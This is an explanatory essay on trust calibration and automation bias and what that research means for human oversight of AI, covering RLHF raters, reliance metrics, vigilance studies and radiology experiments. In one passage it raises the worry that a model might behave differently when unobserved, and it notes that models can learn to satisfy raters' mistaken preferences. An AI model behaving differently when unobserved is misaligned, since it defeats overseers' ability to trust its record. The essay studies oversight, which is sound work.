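# What research on trust calibration has and has not contributed to AI alignment

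## Trust calibration, and why alignment depends on human reviewers

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable that system is. A pilot who leaves an erratic autopilot in charge trusts it too much, and a mill operator who switches off a controller that works well trusts it too little. Human-factors researchers, who study how people operate machines such as aircraft and power plants, have worked on the problem since the 1980s. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), who study how people use computers, joined them in the 1990s. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024) trace this research from Bonnie Muir's 1987 model of trust in decision aids, through John Lee and Neville Moray's 1994 work on operators' trust and self-confidence, to current studies of AI advice.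 They also find that the field still has no single definition of appropriate trust.

Researchers in the younger field of AI alignment try to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems that may come to know more than the people who supervise them. Most of their methods include a step in which someone looks at an AI's output and decides whether to accept it. The older fields have been studying that step, though alignment researchers rarely describe their subject as trust in machines.

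### Where the reviewer sits

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that human raters prefer. A rater, who is a person paid to judge AI outputs, reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Engineers collect many such choices and fit a second model to them, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. In the usual formulation, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

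P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so that equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means a chance of about 88%. Further training then pushes the main model towards answers with high scores. Nothing in this procedure separates an answer that is good from one that raters take to be good. If raters regularly prefer a confident mistake to a hesitant truth, the reward model picks up the preference and the main model comes to satisfy it. In this respect a rater's error does more damage than a pilot's. A pilot who trusts a faulty autopilot leaves the autopilot as it was.

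Evaluation depends on the same kind of judgement. Before a company releases a model, people grade samples of its answers for accuracy or harm. Developers now use other models for much of the grading, but somebody still has to compare the automatic grader's scores with human labels or with answers that people have verified. Evaluation depends less on people when a computer can check the work, as with a formal proof or a program that must pass tests, but a person still decides whether the theorem or the test captures what they wanted.

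An agent is a model that acts by running commands, editing files or using other software. Supervising one requires more of a reviewer than weighing a single recommendation. The interview study *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* reports that a clinician supervising an agent may also need to understand its current state, the actions it has already taken, its next steps, and the conditions under which somebody should stop it.

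All these arrangements depend on the reviewer being able to tell good output from bad. Scalable oversight, which Google DeepMind calls "amplified oversight", covers methods of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check unaided. One method gives the reviewer a second AI that criticises the first one's answer. In another, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which is right. A third breaks a hard question into pieces small enough for a person to verify. With such help, the reviewer must decide how far to believe the critic or the debaters, which is again a problem of trust calibration.

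### An attitude and a behaviour

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, drew together research on trust from psychology, sociology, management and engineering, and studies of AI advice still use their definitions. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. They define reliance as a behaviour. Following the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, they hold that beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because there is no time to engage it or engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on someone they distrust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues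 (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it seems the best course available.

Some writers define trust as an intention, a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers on personal and moral questions, defines it similarly, but still distinguishes trust from reliance, which is whether people act on the advice.

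Measurements support this distinction. Mehrotra and colleagues recount a 1994 study in which Bauhs and Cooke found that information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated with their tendency to follow its recommendations at r = .425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. Scales of general attitude can even predict the opposite of what people do. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. A questionnaire is therefore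 poor evidence about whether a reviewer will catch an error.

Calibration, in Lee and See's usage, is the correspondence between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Machine-learning researchers instead use "calibration" to mean the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Resolution, which matters as much as calibration in Lee and See's sense, is how precisely trust separates different levels of capability. If one system is right 60% of the time and another 95%, and a reviewer trusts them almost equally, the reviewer's trust has poor resolution, even if its average level is about right.

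Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a programmer can trust a coding model to write tests but doubt its handling of passwords. With high temporal specificity, trust follows changes in the machine's performance, not just its long-run record. These finer properties matter most to someone who reviews AI answers one at a time, because knowing that a model is right 80% of the time doesn't help them find the 20% it gets wrong.

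People base their trust on three kinds of information, which Lee and See call performance (what the automation does and how well), process (how its algorithms work) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether the present use fits their intent). Lee and See treat purpose largely as something to communicate, since operators who know what the designers intended will tend to trust the machine to do it. Alignment researchers cannot rely on the designers' intent in this way, because their central worry is that a trained model may not have the purpose its designers intended. A good record under supervision also gives them weaker evidence about a model than it would about an autopilot, because a model might behave differently when nobody is checking.

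Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished use, an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off, from three failures: misuse (over-relying on automation), disuse (neglecting it, commonly after false alarms) and abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused automation when they relied on a malfunctioning navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Abuse is the fault of designers and managers, but it can lead operators to both misuse and disuse.

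### Counting reliance

To measure reliance, an experimenter needs tasks with known answers. The simplest measures are the over-reliance rate, which is the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepts, and the under-reliance rate, which is the share of its right answers that a person rejects.

Take 100 yes-or-no items, on which an AI gives the right answer 80 times. Two reviewers see every answer and accept or reject it.

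| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 14 | 18 |
| Answers accepted in all | 90 | 90 |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 10% |
| Over-reliance rate | 70% | 90% |
| Final score | 82% | 74% |

Reviewer A improves on the AI's own 80% by two points and reviewer B lowers it by six, but anyone who logged only acceptances would see no difference between them.

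Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out the general relation. A reviewer who accepts 90 answers has ten rejections to spend. If all ten fall on wrong answers, the score is 80 + 10 = 90. If all ten fall on right answers, it is 80 − 10 = 70. Where the score lands between those limits depends on how well the reviewer can tell right answers from wrong ones. Somebody with no such ability would on average accept 90% of each, and would score

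0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74

which is exactly B's result. B accepted 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Rejecting ten answers at random would have served just as well.

Matching the acceptance rate to the AI's reliability does not help if the reviewer does nothing else. If the AI is right 80% of the time, someone who blindly accepts 80 of 100 answers can expect 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 correct, which is worse than B. The formula of Schoeffer and colleagues implies that a reviewer who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones does best by never overriding an AI that is right more than half the time. This is a problem for any oversight procedure, because such a reviewer adds cost and appears to provide a check without improving accuracy. Reviewers also cannot always learn to tell the difference. Schemmer and colleagues point out that a person can learn to spot systematic errors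 but not random ones, which have no pattern.

Overall scores can mislead in a similar way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance, which measures how often participants followed right advice or rejected wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. There was no sign that explanations had made them better at telling right advice from wrong.

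Another reason acceptance is weak evidence of reliance is that a person who accepts a wrong answer may already have believed it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have participants answer alone, see the advice and answer again. They exclude cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start, because reliance can't be observed there, and this leaves two measures. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same restriction.

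Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = (cases in which the person was wrong, the AI was right, and the person switched to the right answer) ÷ (all cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right)

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = (cases in which the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the right answer) ÷ (all cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong)

Schemmer and colleagues used two measures of reliance, how often people keep a right answer against wrong advice and how often they give up a wrong answer for right advice. A person who scores 100% on both has followed the AI exactly when they should. In their experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong on half. When the AI gave no explanations, participants kept their right answers 72% of the time but gave up their wrong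 ones only 30% of the time. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this reluctance to switch, because it barely changed, from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it. Schemmer and colleagues also define "appropriate reliance" more strictly than most, as complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone, and their participants did not achieve this.

The totals for reviewers A and B are not enough to calculate RAIR or RSR, because they don't include first answers. Suppose each reviewer had first worked alone and got 70 items right: 60 of the 80 on which the AI was right, and 10 of the 20 on which it was wrong. Suppose also that neither ever changed an answer that matched the AI's. B must then have switched to right advice in 12 of 20 cases (RAIR 0.6) and rejected wrong advice in 2 of 10 (RSR 0.2). A must have switched to right advice in 16 of 20 cases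 (RAIR 0.8) and rejected wrong advice in 6 of 10 (RSR 0.6). Of the 18 wrong AI answers that B accepted, B had already given 10 before seeing the AI's advice.

The same hypothetical case shows how loosely researchers use the term "over-reliance". B accepted 90% of all wrong advice, or 80% (8 of 10) if we count only wrong advice that contradicted a correct first answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) divides those eight harmful switches by all 30 initial disagreements, which gives 27%. Schoeffer and colleagues apply the term to anyone who accepts more answers than the AI gets right, so by their definition A and B over-rely to the same degree. Comparing these rates across studies requires checking their denominators.

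Raees and Papangelis also reviewed current research practice, selecting 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour from 729 search results going back to 2018. Ten simply counted how often people accepted right and wrong advice, ten followed the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two assessed whether the AI's influence on people had done good or harm. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions. Thirteen reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance, although a reviewer who rejects good work also fails. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers as participants, and seven simulated the AI.

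The tasks were mostly classifications with a fixed right answer, so these measures do not fully fit the reviewing that alignment depends on. A rater who compares two essays has no answer key, and Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have hardly explored measures for open-ended output. A programmer who approves an agent's command sees the proposal before forming a view, so there is no first answer from which to compute RAIR or RSR. Schoeffer and colleagues make this objection about AI-assisted decisions in general, and add that a first answer may anchor the second. Asking people to answer first is also a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes them think before they accept advice, so an experiment built this way may record better judgement than the same people would show at work.

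### How earlier findings reach alignment work

Alignment or oversight work can relate to an earlier finding about human reviewers in four ways. The finding is *taken up* when later researchers cite it and it influences their design. For example, a team might read that people drift towards an AI's first suggestion, and so have its raters commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Listing the finding as related work, with no effect on the design, does not count as taking it up.

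A result is *found again* when researchers report it without drawing on the earlier work. The results themselves must match, because two papers on the same topic may have found different things. Finding a result again is useful because it checks whether, for example, a result that holds for pilots also holds for people who grade essays.

*Overlooked* is the more serious criticism. It applies when a design relies on an assumption that earlier findings contradict, such as that one person can stay alert through hours of nearly faultless output. The omission then weakens the design in practice, whether or not the authors had read the earlier work.

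A result is *new* when the earlier research has no equivalent. This is the hardest of the four verdicts to establish, because it depends on a search having found nothing. One good place to look is research on machines whose errors come from the habits of their own reviewers. The older literature had little reason to study these errors, since nobody trained an autopilot on its pilots' approval. A single paper may receive different verdicts for different findings.

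AI safety writing has evidently adopted some vocabulary from human-factors research. According to the digital-policy project CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the international report raises concerns about "automation bias", the human-factors term for following a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Use of the term doesn't establish that any oversight procedure changed as a result; only the design of the procedure can show that.

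Missing citations need the same caution, because they show only that a text does not draw on a work. Its authors may still have known about the work and thought it irrelevant, cut it for space, or absorbed it second-hand from a colleague.

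## Pilots and operators who monitor automation

In the early 1980s, engineers were giving computers control of more of the work in aircraft and chemical plants, but usually kept a person on hand in case something went wrong. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that these people get the hardest part of the job and lose the practice they need to do it.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers automate every task they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill and knowledge of the process, and both fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions. An operator who has spent months watching a screen may overshoot, making the output swing around its target, and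 then be unable to tell whether the original fault or their own correction caused the swings. Because people take over mainly when something has already gone wrong, they need more skill than usual then. Bainbridge worried that the operators of the day were relying on years of experience with manual control that the next generation would never have.

Monitoring the automation is no easier. Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's vigilance research for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

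Finally, Bainbridge argues that the operator has been given "an impossible task". Managers install a computer because it makes some decisions faster and better than people can. The operator therefore cannot check those decisions in real time, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is unclear what the operator should judge them by. Researchers who work on scalable oversight start from much the same difficulty.

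Bainbridge ran no experiment for the paper. Over the next 15 years, psychologists put several of its claims to the test.

### Missing what the machine misses

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simple simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, in some conditions and switched between high and low every ten minutes in others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were detecting substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people with the variable one.

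This was early experimental evidence of complacency, in which people monitor a machine less because it has usually worked. Reliability was constant but low in some routines, so people may have relaxed as much because the machine was predictable as because it was reliable.

When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and changes in the automation's reliability made no difference. They could see the failures, so when they also had to steer and manage fuel, those tasks probably drew their attention away. Complacency is therefore different from the boredom of a long watch, and someone who reviews AI output between other duties is more prone to it than someone who only reviews.

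*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. According to *Automation*, Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, 80 students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button at each waypoint on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and the map were always right.

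The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly. It gave no alert for six, so that participants could make an omission error, which is failing to notice a problem because the machine did not report it. For another six, it gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or map. Following such an instruction is a commission error. Both errors are forms of automation bias.

| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
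|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 is calculated by subtraction from the other averages.) People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events and followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. People without the aid missed an average of 0.18 silent events. Skitka's discussion reports that the aided group was 65% accurate on the silent events, but an average of 2.44 misses implies 59%.

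People without the aid outperformed those who had it on the events where the aid failed, but the published abstract states this as a general result. Over the whole session, the aid gained its users about 11 correct responses and lost them about six. Whether that makes the aid worth using depends on how serious each error is, since an airline would not accept one missed fire in exchange for five more correct button presses.

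On average, the participants estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and their estimate of how often its instructions were correct was similarly low. Although they trusted the aid too little by Lee and See's definition, they followed it too much. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds (correlations of .44 or higher).

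Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency and automation bias both come from how people distribute their attention. Both affect experts as well as novices. Practice alone does not remove complacency, and training and instructions do not reliably prevent automation bias. Part of the reason is that operators learn from experience to skip the checks they were told to make. When a machine is right 99% of the time, skipping a check nearly always does no harm and leaves more time for other tasks.

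Neville Moray objected that such an operator may be behaving sensibly. Someone who checks a reliable instrument as often as its record warrants will still miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To prove complacency, an experimenter has to show that the person checked less often than they should have. This is a fair criticism of studies that count only missed failures, but it does not help a designer who needs someone to catch those failures.

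### Long watches and rare targets

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of rare signals during a monitoring session. Mackworth's watchkeepers looked for brief signals, which they could miss if their attention wandered for a moment. A person reviewing a document or an X-ray image can look for as long as they like, so brief lapses of attention may matter less.

Rarity itself makes people more likely to miss a target. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people in an artificial baggage-screening task were four times as likely to miss a target when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes eye-tracking research that partly explains why. When targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that no target is there.

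Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, explains why this can be reasonable. If a share p of cases contain a target, a person who wants to minimise the total cost of errors should report one only when the evidence is more likely with a target than without by at least this factor:

((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

When a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the factor is 1 if half of all cases contain a target and 99 if one in a hundred does. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the factor at one in a hundred is 1 again. The right response to rare targets therefore depends on how harmful a miss is, and in cancer screening a miss is very harmful.

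In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal caseload of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, while the practice as a whole had missed 30% of them in the clinic. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers.

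Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers, but argue that motivation would, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, reports no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy to produce one.

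For AI review, this means that people catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves, though fewer errors can still get through in total. If the miss rates that Evans and colleagues reported applied to 1,000 AI answers, reviewers would let through 60 errors when half the answers were wrong and three when 1% were. Those three are a serious problem if one of them is much more harmful than the other errors, which is the case that alignment researchers worry about most.

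### Losing track of the situation

An operator who notices a failure still has to understand it. Military pilots called this understanding "situation awareness", and the engineer Mica Endsley later gave the term its most widely used definition. Endsley distinguished three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with an expert system that later failed. People who had left the decisions to the system recovered more slowly than people who had made them without it. They had perceived the basic facts about as well, but they understood the situation less well.

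Bainbridge had described the same thing in process plants, where manual operators came into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must intervene immediately in an automatic system doesn't have that time. A reviewer who has to approve one step of a long task that an AI agent has been doing alone could lack it too.

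### False alarms and misses

Joachim Meyer, who studied responses to warnings, distinguished two habits that the word "trust" covers: compliance, which is acting when a warning sounds, and reliance, which in his narrower sense is carrying on with other work when none does. Frequent false alarms mainly weaken compliance, so people respond late or ignore the warning. If the system often misses real problems, people stop treating silence as a sign of safety and go back to checking the raw data themselves, which takes time from their other tasks.

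Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens found broadly this pattern in 2006 with people who controlled simulated drones. The separation is not perfect. In a later experiment with Jason McCarley, they found that false alarms damaged both habits, perhaps because a false alarm is easier to notice than a missed one.

False alarms are hard to avoid when faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs in one case in 1,000, and an alarm catches 95% of faults but also sounds in 5% of normal cases. It will produce about 53 false alarms for each real one, so operators who learn to ignore it will be right nearly every time. A designer can raise the alarm's threshold to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more faults, and operators who assume that no alarm means no fault will miss them too.

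### What people tried

In a second experiment, Skitka tested the obvious remedies by assigning 144 students to fly alone or in pairs and giving them one of three kinds of training. Half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. The prompt, a second crew member, and training that told people they must verify all failed to reduce either omission or commission errors. Training that explained both kinds of error cut the average number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but made no difference to omission errors. People can double-check an instruction once they know it may be wrong, but when the aid misses a problem, there is no instruction to check.

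In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey let some participants experience failures of a diagnostic aid during training. These participants later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail, but not thoroughly enough to rule out commission errors.

Rotation addresses the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that watchkeepers who alternated half an hour of duty with half an hour of rest kept up their detection rate. But an operator who has just taken over doesn't know what has been happening and, according to Bainbridge, may need half an hour to work it out. Rotation therefore suits tasks in which each item can be judged separately, such as baggage screening, better than continuous processes.

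With adaptive allocation, the machine returns a task to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy reported in 1996 that ten minutes of manual control in the middle of a session improved people's detection of automation failures afterwards. Bainbridge had suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. Both approaches require a person who can do the task, so they can't be used for work that only the AI can do.

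Planted test cases have been in everyday use the longest. Many countries require airport security to use Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. Airports use it mainly to train and monitor staff. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such tests also help people find real targets. In one experiment, 32 students searched for rare letters and found 75.6% of them when the session included planted targets, compared with 68.0% when it did not.

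When all the planted targets were of one type, students became no better at finding the other type. In AI review, planted errors would therefore help reviewers find the kinds of mistakes that a designer has thought of, but might not help them find others. Earlier results also vary. Jeremy Wolfe's group tried seven manipulations, including forced delays and a second searcher, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that these bursts also raised false alarms, which Becker and colleagues did not find with their own. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

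Bainbridge opposed one version of the idea, making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. A planted gun gives an airport screener no reason to distrust the X-ray machine, but a reviewer who finds planted errors in an AI's answers may conclude that the AI is worse than it is and start rejecting good work. Telling reviewers straight away which errors were planted would reduce this risk. It would also weaken the effect of planting errors if that effect depends on targets seeming common, as Becker and colleagues believe.

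### The same errors with modern AI

Researchers have repeated the comparison with radiologists, who now work with AI systems far more capable than a 1990s cockpit aid. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, the readers read them again with a commercial system that is in real use. On 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, which shows that specialists also make omission errors. The AI was wrong on nearly half of the chosen cases, which gave readers more reason to doubt it than they would have in a clinic.

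On 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, the readers cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. The researchers suggest that readers may dismiss false prompts, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports their advice that vendors prioritize reducing missed cancers. Median reading time also rose with the number of prompts, from 25 seconds with none to 34 seconds with four or more.

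Other studies do find commission errors. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. Every case came with a suggestion, so the gap may partly reflect harder cases among those with wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also cautions that the AI was simulated and was wrong on 12 of the 40 test cases.

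Expertise protects people from automation bias more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings reduced the number of readings that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30. The number for very experienced readers stayed at 19 of 30.

A reviewer can also judge a case correctly and still act on the machine's error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes trainee radiologists who received misleading risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. Having the trainees examine the cases more carefully would not have prevented those errors.

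Average performance can still rise, as it did in Skitka's experiment. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports that, across 150 examinations, radiologists distinguished cancer from healthy tissue better overall with AI support.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this research to AI agents. Building on Bainbridge and Endsley, they recommend rotation, training in the signs of fatigue, and procedures that preserve people's skills. It is a position paper and does not test these recommendations. They also warn that when developers train models on feedback from overseers whose judgement has declined, the training can reinforce the decline.

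### What a designer could have predicted by 2010

The research available by 2010 supports these predictions about people who review AI output:

1. When reviewers have other work to do, after about 20 minutes they will catch fewer errors from an AI of constant reliability than from one whose reliability varies.
2. Reviewers will miss a larger share of errors when 1% of outputs contain one than when 50% do, even with no time limit.
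3. Reviewers who have an automatic checker will miss more of the errors it fails to flag than reviewers who have none, even if their overall accuracy is higher.
4. Adding a second reviewer or a reminder to verify will barely change the number of unflagged errors that get through.
5. Frequent false alarms will make reviewers slower to act on real ones, and frequent misses will make them spend more time on unflagged output.
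6. People who have spent months approving an AI's work will do the task worse, when they have to take over, than people who kept practising it.

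## Do AI explanations help people catch AI errors?

The aid in Skitka's experiments gave people instructions without reasons. Researchers in explainable AI build systems that give reasons for their output. They hoped this would help people deal with wrong advice, because people could accept advice when the reasons held up and reject it otherwise.

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations help, because people who saw an AI's advice with explanations usually did better than people who worked alone. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tabulated eight such studies, and in all of them the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one, people classifying hotel reviews as genuine or fake were 51.1% accurate alone and 74.6% accurate with the AI, while the AI alone was 87.0% accurate. When an AI is that much better than its users, anything that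 makes them agree with it more often will raise their scores, whether or not they understand its reasons.

### An AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as the people it advised, to separate understanding from agreement. They recruited 1,626 people who do small paid tasks online and kept about 100 in each condition after screening. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same with 50 Amazon book reviews, and some answered 20 logic questions from a guide to the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the selected reviews, while people in pilot tests were right on 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews. On the LSAT questions, the AI scored 65% and people scored 67%.

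Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases that supported the AI's answer, and for the LSAT it was a sentence or two of argument. One version also explained the AI's second choice, and an "adaptive" version did this only when the AI's confidence was low. Participants learned after each item whether they had been right. On the reviews, they earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI.

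When people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence figure, they did better on all three tasks than either people or the AI did alone. On the beer reviews they scored 89%, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. People who also saw highlights explaining the AI's answer scored 88%, and no style of explanation significantly improved performance on any task.

These flat averages hid two changes that roughly cancelled out. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted its answer more often in both cases. Better explanations did not solve this. On the reviews, highlights chosen by a researcher worked no better than automatic ones. For the LSAT, a researcher wrote a logical argument for every wrong answer, in the same tone and at the same length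 as the arguments for the right ones, so people who received bad advice also received a well-written argument for it.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI misclassified a review, explaining its answer raised accuracy by 5% over showing its confidence alone. Most people could classify these reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the AI make obvious mistakes learned to rely on it less.

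The adaptive version made people disagree more with the AI when its confidence was low, but their accuracy did not rise. Disagreeing helped only if their own answer was right, and they still had to find the AI's high-confidence errors.

Explanations may have helped so little because few participants used them to check the AI's reasoning. Of those who saw explanations and described how they had used the AI, 42% mentioned the explanations, but only 5% said they had used them this way. Another 9% said they had used the highlights to read faster.

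### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argued that people rarely weigh each explanation. Instead, they form a rule of thumb about how good the AI is and apply it to every item, and simply seeing an explanation makes the AI seem more competent. If this is right, improving the explanations will not help much until something makes people read them. Doctors use cognitive forcing techniques, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, for a similar purpose, and Buçinca and colleagues adapted the approach to AI advice.

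The study's 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from about ten options. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing versions, participants saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

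When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time in the ordinary versions and 48% with cognitive forcing (d = 0.36, about a third of a standard deviation). The share who chose the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% (d = 0.66), but people without any AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same meals. On the full decision, which also included choosing a replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could easily be chance.

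The AI made these errors when it failed to recognise the starchiest food on the plate. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so participants could have caught them by comparing the list with the photograph.

Cognitive forcing made little difference to overall accuracy. People chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. With forcing, they did 19 points better on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, so they must have done about five points worse when it was right. Forcing therefore reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance.

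Buçinca and colleagues also report that people liked the system less with forcing, but the evidence for this is weaker than their summary suggests. On five-point scales, trust averaged 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without, and willingness to use the system averaged 3.62 and 3.78. Neither difference was significant, though people rated the forcing versions as more complex. The evidence for a trade-off is mainly correlational. People who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse when the AI was wrong.

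The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the share of fully correct decisions when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it went from 3% to 6%, which was not significant.

### Making errors cheap to check

People who accept wrong AI advice may be making a reasonable choice about effort. They can do the task themselves, check the AI's explanation, or accept its answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort each option takes against its benefits. Many earlier explanations took about as much effort to check as the task itself, so they gave people no new reason to check.

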